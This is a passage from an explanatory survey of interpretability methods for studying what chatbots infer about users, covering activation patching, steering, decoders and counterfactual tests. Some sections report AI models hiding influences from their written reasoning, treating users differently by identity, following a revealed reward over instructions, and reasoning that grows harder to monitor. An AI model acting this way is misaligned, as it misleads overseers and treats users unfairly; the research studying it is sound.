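In the MLP, replacing one direction had a large effect, while replacing the entire activation slightly strengthened the original answer, as one would expect if the patch had created its own route. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned. In the residual stream, the effect persisted under both checks. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that the three attention heads most responsible for the answer don't read.

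They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every contribution to a position has to pass through, and looking for other evidence besides the final effect. For the cautious advice, the most useful extra test would be to replace all the activations at the chosen location with those from the woman's conversation. If patching the single direction changes the advice but replacing all the activations doesn't, the researchers should suspect that the patch is misleading.

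### The reply from the developers of the method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that these patches are not illusions. Activations vary in many directions as the input changes, and there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore. In their view, DAS reveals how the network's representations are arranged.

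They show that the check for a disconnected part also rejects h3, the value that carries the signal in the small network. Only the combination 2·h2 + h3 affects the output, so part of the direction (0, 0, 1) counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full patch, and reproduces only 20% of the effect.

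The 20% figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the usual patching formula requires, it transfers the full effect. The rescaled remainder of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) does too, because both remainders are multiples of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of the effect, which is more than h3 keeps. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, and the objection holds, though for a slightly different reason.

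Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because changing the axes would make (1, 1, 0) the direction that carries the signal. They consider it more meaningful in a real transformer, where the same kind of change would mix the activations of separate components.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 results. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half of the preference, though the answer would stay the same. The original group argues that several components often share a job, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Both arguments are reasonable, which is a reason to report both how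 often the answer changes and how much of the preference is removed. An edit to a user profile could likewise make "expensive" more probable in every conversation without changing any of the hotels the chatbot names.

Another criticism concerns an experiment in which a patch makes a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The researchers derived each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction only has to produce the other run's answer to pass this test, so its success is very weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

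In practice, the two groups disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, patches changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. Both groups would look for the name's position in the residual stream. They still disagree about how to recognise a misleading patch. Replacing everything at a location seems a better test than removing the disconnected part of a direction, because it uses only activations that a real input produced and doesn't depend on how one divides up the directions. It can still miss two contributions that normally cancel, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely but can't exclude.

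### A test that any network can pass

DAS uses an alignment map to convert the activations into new variables, swaps one of these variables between two runs, and converts the result back into activations. In the original method the map is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, practically any network that solves a task passes as an implementation of any procedure for solving it.

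The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that lead to it. A sufficiently flexible map can identify both inputs from their activations, compute the answer the procedure would give after the swap, and return activations that make the network give that answer. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performed, much as a powerful probe could compute the Othello board itself.

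In practice, flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on the task with two names, even on untrained Pythia models with random weights. They also scored highly on the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task. Linear maps were more informative. On the 410M model, which begins to learn the task around step 3,000, their scores roughly followed the model's ability, though they sometimes exceeded it.

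If the map is flexible enough, a chatbot with random weights could pass every swap in the hotel test for a wealth state, including the ones with the yacht owner's wine and George's yacht. A high score would then be no evidence that the chatbot has inferred anything about anyone.

Restricting the map makes the test informative again, but the restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the attribute linearly, and otherwise see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists consider even linear maps too permissive, while others find them too restrictive. It adds that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly.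 Linear maps therefore seem a sensible default.

Testing on new inputs is a more practical safeguard. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Researchers could similarly train a map for wealth on text about yachts and camping trips, then test it on text about inheritances and unpaid rent. They should also run the same search on a copy of the chatbot with random weights, and count only the accuracy above that baseline.

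Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a normal language model. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that it uses to choose between "is" and "are". A patch along a line halfway between the neuron and this direction lets the subject's gender determine the verb, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The paper reports that DAS found such combinations in trained models, both for agreement in sentences and for two-digit addition.

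In the small network with h2, the influential value was always zero in ordinary runs. Here the model uses the influential direction all the time, so looking for dormant directions wouldn't expose the problem. In a chatbot, the patched direction might combine an unused reading of gender with a price direction that responds to budget words. Patching from a woman's conversation would then change the hotel prices, even if gender never affects them in ordinary use. Researchers could check for this by changing only the user's gender in ordinary conversations and seeing whether the price direction responds. If it doesn't, the patch created the link between gender and price.

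### The concept or the form of the answer

An edit may act through a route that the network uses and still change something other than the intended concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* that multiple-choice tests make this easy to overlook. They had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

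The researchers built each steering edit from the difference between the model's average activations for two classes, measured just before the answer. When they built the edits, A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. An edit towards "expected" raised the score of C. This could mean that the edit shifted the model's classification of the behaviour towards "expected", or only that it made the letter C more likely. To find out which, they kept the edit fixed and reassigned the letters.

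The table shows four of the six assignments. Each number is the change in the target answer's score relative to the score of the class the edit steers away from. The numbers are averaged over models and pairs of classes, after subtracting the effect of random edits.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
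| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |

In all five new assignments of letters to meanings, the effect followed the letter more than the meaning. When the options were reordered, it also followed the letter more than the position. The effect was weaker with the labels X, Y, Z and 1, 2, 3, but an edit built for C still favoured Z and 3.

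Most of the edit contributed almost nothing to this effect. Gao and colleagues isolated the part of the edit in directions that the option letters' scores are sensitive to. This part made up 15.4% of the edit's squared length but retained 96.3% of the shift towards the original letter, while the remainder retained 1.0%. When they built the edit from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, the shift almost vanished.

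Qwen2.5-7B, however, followed an answer's meaning more than its letter once the row order and the kind of label also varied. On a dataset of actions that the models had to rate as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning in all five new assignments. A multiple-choice gain can therefore reflect a real change of judgement, but the gain alone isn't enough to show that it does.

Testing an edit on free text can give the opposite result from testing it on multiple-choice questions. Gao and colleagues applied published steering directions to two Llama 2 chat models. The direction for refusal greatly raised scores on questions with options A and B but did not increase refusals when the models wrote freely. The direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not raise the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic.

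Several tests of user models may detect or change which word or letter the model outputs, rather than how it represents the user. Part of the effect of Holmov and colleagues' edits might come from favouring an option letter, although averaging over versions of each question should reduce this. In Choi and colleagues' infobox test, an edit might raise the probability of the word "France" without leading the chatbot to treat the user as French. The directions of TalkTuner's reading probes may partly encode the word that completes the appended sentence.

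To check a button labelled "older adult", a researcher could keep the edit fixed and ask the chatbot for the user's age, first with the answer options in a new order and then with the answer in words. Finally, the researcher would make an ordinary request, such as for a week's exercise plan, that the chatbot can answer without naming an age.

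## Can one simply ask the model what it thinks of the user?

A user can ask any chatbot in one sentence, even if outsiders can't read its activations. But the reply is only a stated belief, which may not be what the model uses to answer other questions. Rosa's chatbot gave her country as the United Kingdom and then sent her to an American licensing office, so asking it would not have helped her understand the advice.

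### How a stated belief can go wrong

Asking a model what it thinks of the user can create the belief it reports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues from the whole conversation that it hadn't combined when it wrote its earlier answer. The paper makes this point about whether a model had recognised a safety test, but a question about the user's income raises the same problem, as does the sentence about age that TalkTuner appends.

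They add that a follow-up question relies on the model to report honestly. For user attributes, a more ordinary obstacle is that training discourages chatbots from commenting on a person's race or gender. This may be why the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested almost never named the stereotyped group when users asked about their own demographics, even when a probe detected that group in the activations. So when a model answers "I can't tell", that is weak evidence that it has assumed nothing about the user.

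A small model may also be bad at answering the question. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* treats Llama-3.2 3B's tendency to answer "child" as a gap between what the model encodes and what it can report. But the question always listed "child" first, and the scoring used the first age group in the reply, so a reply that repeated the list would have counted as "child". Shuffling the options would show how much of the gap comes from their order.

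The author also gave each age group a random six-character code and told the model to include the code for the user's group. Accuracy was again low, but it rose when the author steered the model towards the user's true age group and fell when the author steered it away. The codes are a good control because an edit that only favours the word "adult" shouldn't produce the right code. But the author used the true label to choose the direction of each edit, so the edit supplied the right answer. The improvement therefore shows that the model's report depends on this direction, but not that steering revealed information the model already had.

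### Explanations and introspection

A chatbot that has suggested a cheap hotel may explain, when asked, that the user seemed to be on a budget. But it could have come up with this explanation afterwards by rereading the conversation, as anyone else could. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues cite this result and more recent work by Betley and colleagues, who found that models' values influenced their answers, for instance by leading them to favour their own developer, and that the models often didn't mention this in their reasoning.

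Some self-reports do depend on internal states. Conversation alone can't distinguish introspection from an invented account, so *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study from October 2025, tested models by adding the representation of a known concept to their activations and asking them about their internal states. Since the concept came from the edit and not from the text, a correct report is evidence that the model has some access to the edited state. In some scenarios, models noticed the added concept and named it correctly.

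For a user model, one could steer the chatbot towards "older adult" during a neutral conversation and ask it how old the user is. Edits by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti and by Holmov and colleagues have changed models' answers about users in this way. But an edit that makes a model answer "Nigeria" needn't involve introspection, because the direction may simply make that answer more likely. Even an accurate report of an internal state wouldn't show that the model's hotel suggestions depend on that state.

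### Does written reasoning mention the user?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an assumption about the user might appear there without anyone asking for it. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- made-up people with the same employers as the first group
- celebrities from outside AI
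- made-up members of the general US population

They ran most of the tests in Claude Code, where the identity appeared in the user's email address, the name of the working folder and a memory file. The model never had to discuss the user. It had four tasks, each with about 100 items that were the same for every identity:

- It chose what to do in an ethical dilemma, then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way.
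- It estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question.
- It graded an assistant's response from 1 to 10.
- It answered borderline requests, which could be harmful or innocent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other tasks. With well-known AI people, Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own actions and 1.5 points less confident about the exam questions than with the general population. Sonnet 4.6's grades were 0.11 points lower on average. These average differences are small but highly significant, and the differences between individuals are much larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Sonnet 5 was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests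 with suspicion. For Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. The study found no evidence that any of these people had sought special treatment.

The exact cue also mattered. Suspicion fell by 11 points with Askell's published email address but by only 3.3 with an address the researchers constructed from her name and employer, although both addresses identify her.

The researchers then used another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to search the reasoning for references to the user's identity. The search covered the identities with the most extreme shifts, where such references should matter most, and found them in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). GPT-5.4-mini missed few references in a check against human labels. However, the researchers could see only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may omit parts of it. They also counted trials without any reasoning as having no reference, so the rate among trials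 with reasoning may be higher.

The researchers ran a more direct test by switching the reasoning off. In the dilemmas, confidence had dropped by 1.34 or 1.52 points for well-known AI people, depending on which kind of email address the researchers used. Without reasoning, it still dropped by 1.07 or 1.26 points. About 80% of the effect remained, so most of it didn't depend on the written reasoning.

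When a memory file instead described a made-up user as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, confidence fell by 3.82 points with reasoning and by 1.70 without it. The reasoning also mentioned the user much more often, in up to 25% of responses for some identities. Written reasoning can therefore account for part of an effect when the prompt states the relevant fact, but reveal almost nothing when the model recognises a name.

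To see whether this was peculiar to Claude Sonnet, the researchers compared Askell with four made-up users on 24 models from six families, using a system prompt in place of Claude Code. Her identity lowered confidence in 22 of the models, significantly so in 16. How often the reasoning mentioned the user varied enormously:

| Model | Reasoning that mentions the user |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% |
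| Latest GPT and Claude models | Below 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% |

The latest GPT and Claude models still changed their behaviour, so the user's identity may affect what they do even when their reasoning doesn't mention the user. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a reason to expect written reasoning to become less informative in general. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

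Zhong and colleagues measured behaviour, not internal states. They describe models as recognising users, and this does happen. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a name and a profession and asked what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people. But a name could also change an answer by association. If texts about Askell often discuss how uncertain an AI's behaviour is, her name might make a model more hesitant even if the model infers nothing about who is typing.

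Repeating the experiment on another model, GLM-5.2, suggests that recognition isn't always necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest overall shift, a made-up person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranked second, and Askell ranked only 45th. The model can't have recognised the made-up person, but it may have inferred something from the employer. Editing the activations could help separate recognition from inference, but outsiders can't do that with Claude.

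### Profiles that users recognise

A language model can also write a profile from a person's past conversations. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool for this, the Reflective Layer, and tried it with 18 regular ChatGPT users. The tool extracts facts from the messages in a user's exported chat history. In the paper's example, a user wants help with a sick-leave note and says she can still send a client some work that evening. The tool infers, with a stated confidence of 78%, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

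Each participant rated 12 inferences about themselves, except one who rated 11, for a total of 215. Participants had picked six that stood out to them, and the tool selected the rest as the most sensitive. They rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate, meaning at least 4 on a five-point scale.

This agreement is hard to judge without a comparison. Many people worry about work when they are ill, so a participant might also have accepted inferences that the tool had drawn from someone else's chats. Including some of those inferences would show how much of the agreement was specific to the person.

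Even complete agreement would only show that the profile matches the user. The inferences came from a separate series of prompts, run on the exported messages after the conversations ended, and didn't draw on ChatGPT's activations. The tool could also combine facts from many conversations, while ChatGPT may have had only one of them in its context when it wrote a given answer. Monteiro and colleagues don't claim that the profile shows what ChatGPT inferred. They wanted to study people's reactions to plausible inferences, whether or not ChatGPT had made the same ones.

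Participants' comments show how easy it is to forget this. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She also wanted to be able to tell the chatbot when an inference was wrong. Such a correction would improve the profile, but it wouldn't change ChatGPT's answers unless ChatGPT used the profile.

The tool also made the kind of mistake that the George sentences test for. One participant pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made the same mistake.

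A written profile can affect answers if a system puts it into the chatbot's context. Monteiro and colleagues adapted their method from one designed to let an assistant read inferences about the user in the background. When the profile is in the context, one can delete a line from it and see whether the answer changes.

### Putting activations into words

Unlike a prompted profile, a decoder starts from the activations of the model in question. The decoder that Choi and colleagues trained to describe users, which outperformed direct questioning, is a specialised version of the kind introduced in *LatentQA*. In that paper, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations. They gave a model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and then an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. The decoder learned to use the resulting activations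 to answer questions such as how the assistant would speak. The 16,732 training examples covered goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt.

To stop the decoder from copying the instruction, Pan and colleagues sometimes withheld the activations at the instruction's tokens, as Choi and colleagues also did. In one of their examples, a hidden prompt tells the model to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The model then writes a sentence about a codebreaker, which would also suit Alan Turing. The decoder receives only the activations from the user's message, yet it correctly names information theory as the persona's most famous discovery. So the activations contained information about the persona that couldn't be determined from the visible conversation, though perhaps only a trace of the name in the hidden prompt.

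Among later designs, activation oracles also answer questions about activations, but they first train on a simpler task, such as reproducing the text that came before an activation. Predictive concept decoders compress the activations into a short list of concepts and answer from that list alone, which makes it easier to see where an answer came from. If the answer was "retired" and the list contained only "grandchildren" and "knitting", the decoder must have inferred retirement itself.

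Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dispense with questions. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first part describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

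A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers used these descriptions to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

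This is one of the best examples of a decoder revealing an assumption about the user that nobody thought to ask about. But the activations might instead represent a plan to write in Russian, and the autoencoder might have turned that plan into a statement about the user. The training data would encourage such a plan whether or not the model formed any belief about the user's first language.

### Is the decoder reading or guessing?

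A decoder is a language model with its own knowledge and stereotypes. If it can recover the conversation from the other model's activations, it can guess the user's attributes from the conversation, and that guess may look like a report of what the other model assumed.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this could explain earlier successes. They used six sets of factual questions, such as which sport an athlete plays, that researchers had used to evaluate decoders. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, both the baseline and a decoder trained on the LatentQA data scored 0.64 on average. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68 and the decoder 0.61. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't require information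 about the model's internal state.

They then showed that guessing from recovered text was feasible. They trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy scored from 0.42 to 0.82 on the six sets, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for the decoder.

Neither experiment proves that the decoder works this way, since two methods can get the same score in different ways. In a third, more direct experiment, Li and colleagues created cases in which the decoder had learned a fact that the model under study had not. The decoder often answered with that fact, although the other model's activations couldn't have contained it.

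Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions revealed things like a user's gender or occupation. They concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests. They also argue that a question makes guessing easier. An activation oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can give a plausible answer without relying on the activation, whereas an autoencoder gets no question that could hint at the answer. Results from the oracles they trained support this worry, since rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% and some answers were confident but made up.

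The autoencoder also produces false claims, including quotations that don't occur in the text. Its claims about general themes were more often right than its claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text. A false claim about the user might recur just as consistently if the autoencoder kept making the same error.

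### Tests that separate the two

A decoder is best tested on conversations where a reader of the text would guess one thing about the user and the model assumes another. Researchers could create such conversations by training a chatbot to treat everyone who mentions cricket as Canadian, so that it gives them Canadian tax advice. A decoder trained before this change would not have learned to link cricket with Canada. An answer of "Canada" would therefore probably come from the chatbot's state, while "India" or "England" would probably be a guess based on the word "cricket".

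Researchers can also change the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. On all six sets of prompts, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model was steered towards the idea and less often when it was steered away. A decoder that relied only on the original text wouldn't have responded to the steering. However, the researchers edited every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so it may have just detected the added vector. A stronger test would edit only an earlier layer and check that the description and the model's answers change together.

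The autoencoder allows a test in the other direction, because its second part converts words into activations. In one experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but also revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers took a description of the activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions into activations and used the difference to steer the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit. Because the new description didn't ask for an odd number, the edit seems to have changed how the model represented the situation, not just which word it would produce. An earlier edit, meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

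Lindsey says it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise scepticism about the individual factual claims in their autoencoder's descriptions. An investigator can treat a doubtful description as a lead and check it by other means, while someone who reads "native Russian speaker" on a panel beside their chat cannot check the description.

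The same kind of edit could help distinguish a belief from a plan in that case. Researchers could change only the description of the user, from a native speaker of Russian to a native speaker of English, and see whether the reply switches to English. They could then ask the model for English text that depends on the user's background, such as advice on which English sounds to practise. A plan to write in Russian would not by itself lead the model to choose the sounds that Russian speakers find difficult.

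## Did the profile shape this particular answer?

Suppose researchers have shown that Rosa's chatbot has an internal state for the user's country, that the panel reports this state correctly, and that changing it changes the answers to many requests. Rosa still doesn't know whether this state is why the chatbot told her to go to the DMV. The chatbot might give that answer to everyone who asks in English about a driver's licence.

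In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning to explain the gap. Association concerns what occurs together, such as a probe's score and a user's attribute. Intervention concerns what happens when we change something, as in steering. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Rosa is asking a counterfactual question, but most of the evidence about user models comes from interventions.

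An average effect can understate or overstate how much a profile changed a particular answer. If a profile raises the price of a hotel by $100 in one conversation out of ten, the average effect is $10, but one user pays $100 more and the other nine get the answer they would have got anyway. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Gemma's salary recommendations for two people who had discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,678 if they belonged to the same demographic group and $1,681 if they didn't, so the group made little difference on average. But Gemma could have raised one person's figure and lowered another's because of something it inferred about them.

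### When do inferences about the user change the advice?

*What gives you away* was followed by a forum post on this question, by the same author and also from August 2026. In three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B), steering towards higher socioeconomic status raised the suggested salaries by 141%. As with TalkTuner's buttons, this shows how much an edit can change the advice, but it doesn't measure how much the state changes an ordinary answer.

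The author then tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 by changing what the user wrote. One simulated user talked about Aspen and boarding school, and another about double shifts and trouble heating their apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and the author asked the model to estimate their income only after it had answered. Gemini estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, yet it had recommended salaries of about $147,500 and $145,000. Claude showed the same general pattern, while GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure.

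The post treats this as a case in which a model forms an opinion of the user but doesn't act on it. That may be right, but Gemini may not have estimated anyone's income until the author asked. A person's background is also a poor reason to recommend a different salary for the same job, so similar figures don't show that the model suppressed anything. A difference of $2,500 could easily be ordinary variation between replies.

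For books and travel, small changes in style did shift the suggestions. A bubbly request with an emoji was more likely to get romance novels, while a blunt one was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. When asked later, the model guessed that the bubbly user was a woman. The author acknowledges, though, that an emoji also makes a message more whimsical, which could lead directly to lighter books.

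The author suspects that training has limited where models apply the stereotypes without removing them, so that they affect matters of taste more than decisions that could do harm. When the models wrote stories, a character called José earned about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. When users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models based the budget on $4,000 a month for both names.

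A much larger study contradicts part of this account. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations to commercial and open models. In the main experiment, the candidates differed only in their first names and the matching pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The models also gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority for women, and stock options and relocation assistance a higher priority for men.

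In the forum post, by contrast, Emily and Michael got the same answer when they signed the same request. The two studies used different models, and pronouns make a person's gender more obvious than a signature does. Still, a gap of $15,915 is hard to reconcile with the idea that gender doesn't affect models' salary advice. Bias can enter this kind of advice because, as *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) points out, an opening offer depends partly on a judgment about how aggressively to negotiate.

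We can infer little about one woman's answer, even from these results. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman 54% of the time with the smallest gap and 65% with the largest. A woman who got a low figure therefore can't conclude that her name was the reason.

### Running the same conversation many times

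With access to the activations, researchers can test a single answer as follows:

1. Keep the whole conversation word for word, including any hidden instructions and the chatbot's earlier replies.
2. Replace only the user state, with its value from a similar conversation in which the attribute is different.
3. Generate many replies with the original state and many with the replacement, using the same settings.
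4. Check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce.

They need many replies because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Here are some invented results for Rosa's question about her licence:

| State during the reply | Replies that mention the DMV |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| From a conversation with a Canadian user | 5 of 20 |
| Original plus a random edit of the same size | 17 of 20 |

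If the state made no difference, it wouldn't matter which replies we labeled "original" and which "replaced". So we can pool these 40 replies, split them at random into two groups of 20, and count how often the groups differ by 13 or more. This happens in fewer than one split in 10,000. The random edit barely changed the answers, so the disturbance from editing alone doesn't explain the result either.

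A single reply of each kind would be much less informative. At these rates, in 18% of pairs of replies from the unedited chatbot, only one reply would mention the DMV. Comparing one reply from the unedited chatbot with one from the edited chatbot would fail to show the DMV disappearing about a third of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.75).

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a more general version of the test for advice with no single word to count. This version converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar replies are within the original set and between the two sets. The test compares these two collections of similarities, and randomly reshuffling the replies shows how large a difference to expect by chance.

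The reshuffling matters because the difference is rarely zero. When Rauba and colleagues put "Act as a doctor" before a health question, GPT-4's replies scored 0.22 on their measure of change, which was within the range of chance. "Act as a comedian" scored 0.32, which was outside that range. They applied the calculation to changed prompts and swapped models, but it would also work for an edited user state.

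Testing many attributes in a panel also raises the risk that at least one will appear to matter by chance. To keep that risk at 5% across 13 attributes, each would have to pass at a significance level of about 0.4%. An attribute that fails may still have had an effect that was too small to detect with the number of replies, or that the similarity measure missed.

### Would this exact reply have been different?

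The invented results show that the state made a mention of the DMV much more likely in Rosa's conversation. They don't quite settle whether the reply she received would have been different otherwise, because chance also affected it.

If the rates are exact, the DMV appears in 90 of 100 original replies and in 25 of the 100 replies the same runs would have produced under the replaced state. At most 25 of the 90 runs that mentioned the DMV could have kept it, so at least 65 lost it. Only 10 runs lacked it originally, so at least 15 of the 90 must have kept it and at most 75 lost it. The probability that Rosa's own reply depended on the state is therefore between 72% (65 out of 90) and 83% (75 out of 90). More runs would make the two rates more precise, but they couldn't reduce this range to a single value.

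Ravfogel and colleagues close this gap by reusing the randomness behind the original reply. One can describe a chatbot's choice of token as adding a random number to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

Suppose "DMV" has a score of 3.0 and "provincial" has 1.0, and the random numbers added to them are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 1.9, so the chatbot writes "DMV". If replacing the state lowers the score of "DMV" to 1.5, the same random numbers give totals of 1.7 and 1.9, and the chatbot writes "provincial". We don't normally know the random numbers, but the words the chatbot chose limit the possible values. The algorithm draws random numbers consistent with the reply and runs the edited model with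 them.

The result depends on an assumption about how the chatbot uses randomness to pick tokens. Other ways of using randomness would give the tokens the same probabilities but lead to different counterfactual replies, and we can't determine which is correct from any number of ordinary runs. The problem doesn't arise for a chatbot that always picks the highest-scoring token, since one rerun shows exactly what the edit changes.

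The same experiments show how easily an edit alters text it shouldn't affect. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model's knowledge so that the Louvre was in Rome, or koalas came from New Zealand, and then regenerated sentences on unrelated subjects. These were the most precise edits they tried, yet the sentences still changed by 10–15%. One different word early in a reply can change the rest. For Rosa, researchers should therefore apply the same edit to a question about converting miles to kilometres and check that the answer stays the same.

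### A cheaper test with token probabilities

Instead of generating new replies, one can take the existing reply and calculate how probable it is under each state. If y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens, the difference is

score = Σ [ log p(yₜ | earlier text, original state) − log p(yₜ | earlier text, replaced state) ]

This takes only one pass through the network per state and shows where in the reply the state mattered. If the probability of "DMV" falls from 0.90 to 0.25, that token adds about 1.28 to the score (with natural logarithms), while words like "the" and "to" add almost nothing.

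However, the score has no natural zero point. The unedited model produced the reply, so on average any edit that affects the probabilities will make that reply less likely. A positive score means little without a comparison to the scores from random edits of the same size.

Probabilities also depend on wording, not just meaning. Rauba and colleagues note that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" can have different probabilities although they recommend the same treatment. Also, once the reply contains "DMV", the model will probably repeat it whatever the user state is, so later mentions will seem independent of the state. The scores are a good way to choose which replies and words to put through the full test.

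### When the words and the profile both suffice

A user who has mentioned unpaid rent asks for the cheapest flight to Hawaii, and the chatbot suggests one with a connection. Suppose the four possible combinations turn out like this:

| Request | Wealth state | Suggested flight |
|---|---|---|
| "The cheapest flight" | Poor | Connecting |
| "The cheapest flight" | Rich | Connecting |
| "A flight" | Poor | Connecting |
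| "A flight" | Rich | Direct |

The top row is the real conversation. Replacing only the state doesn't change the answer, and neither does removing only "cheapest", so testing one change at a time would reveal no cause for the connecting flight.

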